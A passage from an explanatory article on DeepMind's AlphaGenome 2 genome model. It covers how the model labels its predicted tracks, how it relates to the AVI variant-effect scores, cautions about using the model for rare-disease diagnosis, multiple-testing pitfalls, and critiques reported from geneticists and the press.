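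The new model can also fill in measurements that nobody has made. For example, it may predict histone marks in a cell type where laboratories have measured only accessibility. Each predicted track has one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| observed | The training data included this measurement for this condition |
| imputed_supported | Nobody measured it, but the model can infer it from another measurement in the same condition |
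| imputed_exploratory | DeepMind has not tested predictions of this kind, and advises treating them as hypotheses |

Researchers should not base an expensive experiment on an exploratory track alone. For splicing, DeepMind advises using only conditions with observed splicing data or RNA-seq that covers the full length of the RNA.

DeepMind recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses. It suggests the first version for reproducing the *Nature* paper, scoring a variant across all tissues at once, and predicting PRO-cap. Version 2 lacks the first version's quantile scores.

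The AVI scores still appear to come from the first AlphaGenome model. Gayoso and colleagues describe new scores for nearly 7 million variants, not 9 billion, and in late November DeepMind's FAQ still cited the September paper for the Atlas scores. AVI has a PRO-cap input that AlphaGenome 2 cannot supply, so DeepMind would have to change the inputs and retrain AVI to use the new model's predictions. Computing those predictions could also take too long. If each variant took one second per condition, scoring 9 billion variants in 300 conditions would take a single machine about 86,000 years.

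AlphaGenome 2's precomputed scores will be of little use for most rare diseases, because they mostly cover common variants, which a rare-disease team discards at the start. It is more useful to rank variants across the whole genome with AVI, then run AlphaGenome 2 on the shortlist. Fifty variants in ten relevant cell types would need only 500 predictions.

A researcher who wants to know why a variant has a high AVI score should check the predictions of the first AlphaGenome, because the score was built from them. AlphaGenome 2's predictions are probably a better guide to which cells to use in an experiment. If the first model predicts a large fall in accessibility and the second predicts none in any relevant cell type, the AVI score may be based on an error, and the variant should probably move down the list.

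AlphaGenome 2 could also keep variants like E from being overlooked. Gayoso and colleagues report state-of-the-art results in linking enhancers to the genes they control, so the model might show that E weakens its enhancer in heart muscle cells and identify the gene that becomes less active. But checking more cell types raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 300 conditions independently had a 1% chance of showing a large change by mistake, 95% of harmless variants would show at least one. The figure would be lower in practice because real conditions overlap, but it is still better to choose the cell types in advance.

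### Cautions from geneticists and users

In Nature's *DeepMind’s new genome ‘atlas’ charts effects of all 9 billion human gene* (2026), an outside researcher cautions that the predictions will not replace laboratory experiments or the details of individual cases in diagnosis. For example, the heart patient's variants A and B have the same AVI score, but if a healthy grandparent carries A, then B becomes the more likely cause. No calculation from the DNA letters around the two variants could reveal that the grandparent carries A.

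Scientific American similarly wrote that the first AlphaGenome's results "can't be easily applied to individual humans". One reason is that the Atlas changes one letter of the reference genome at a time. A patient has two copies of most genes and millions of other variants, one of which may weaken or strengthen the effect of the variant being scored. Randolph and Hall also note that single-letter changes are only some of the genetic changes that can cause disease. Some patients are ill because a large piece of a chromosome is missing or duplicated, and a ranking of SNVs cannot identify such a cause.

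The Live Science article *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* warns that the predictions are not always accurate. It also quotes Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute, who said the Atlas "looks like a great resource". The article says Findlay was not involved in the project, although Google DeepMind thanks a Greg Findlay for support and feedback.

*GIA*, the study of DNA sites whose chemical marks change with age, interprets its predictions cautiously. It ranked 15 variants using AlphaGenome's own predictions, not AVI. The top-ranked variant, in the gene *FHL2*, was predicted to raise accessibility to about three times the normal level in one type of blood precursor cell. The second scored less than half as high on the model's logarithmic scale. *GIA* still presents the result as a reason to test this stretch of DNA, not as a discovery about ageing.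 People may inherit the variant together with a neighbouring one that is the real cause, and the predictions combine several types of blood cell.

The study also compared the 15 variants with 15 similar controls. After correction for multiple tests, none of the ten AlphaGenome measures distinguished the two groups. A variant can rank first even when nothing in the list is unusual, so a laboratory can score matched control variants and check how often one ranks as high as its best candidate.
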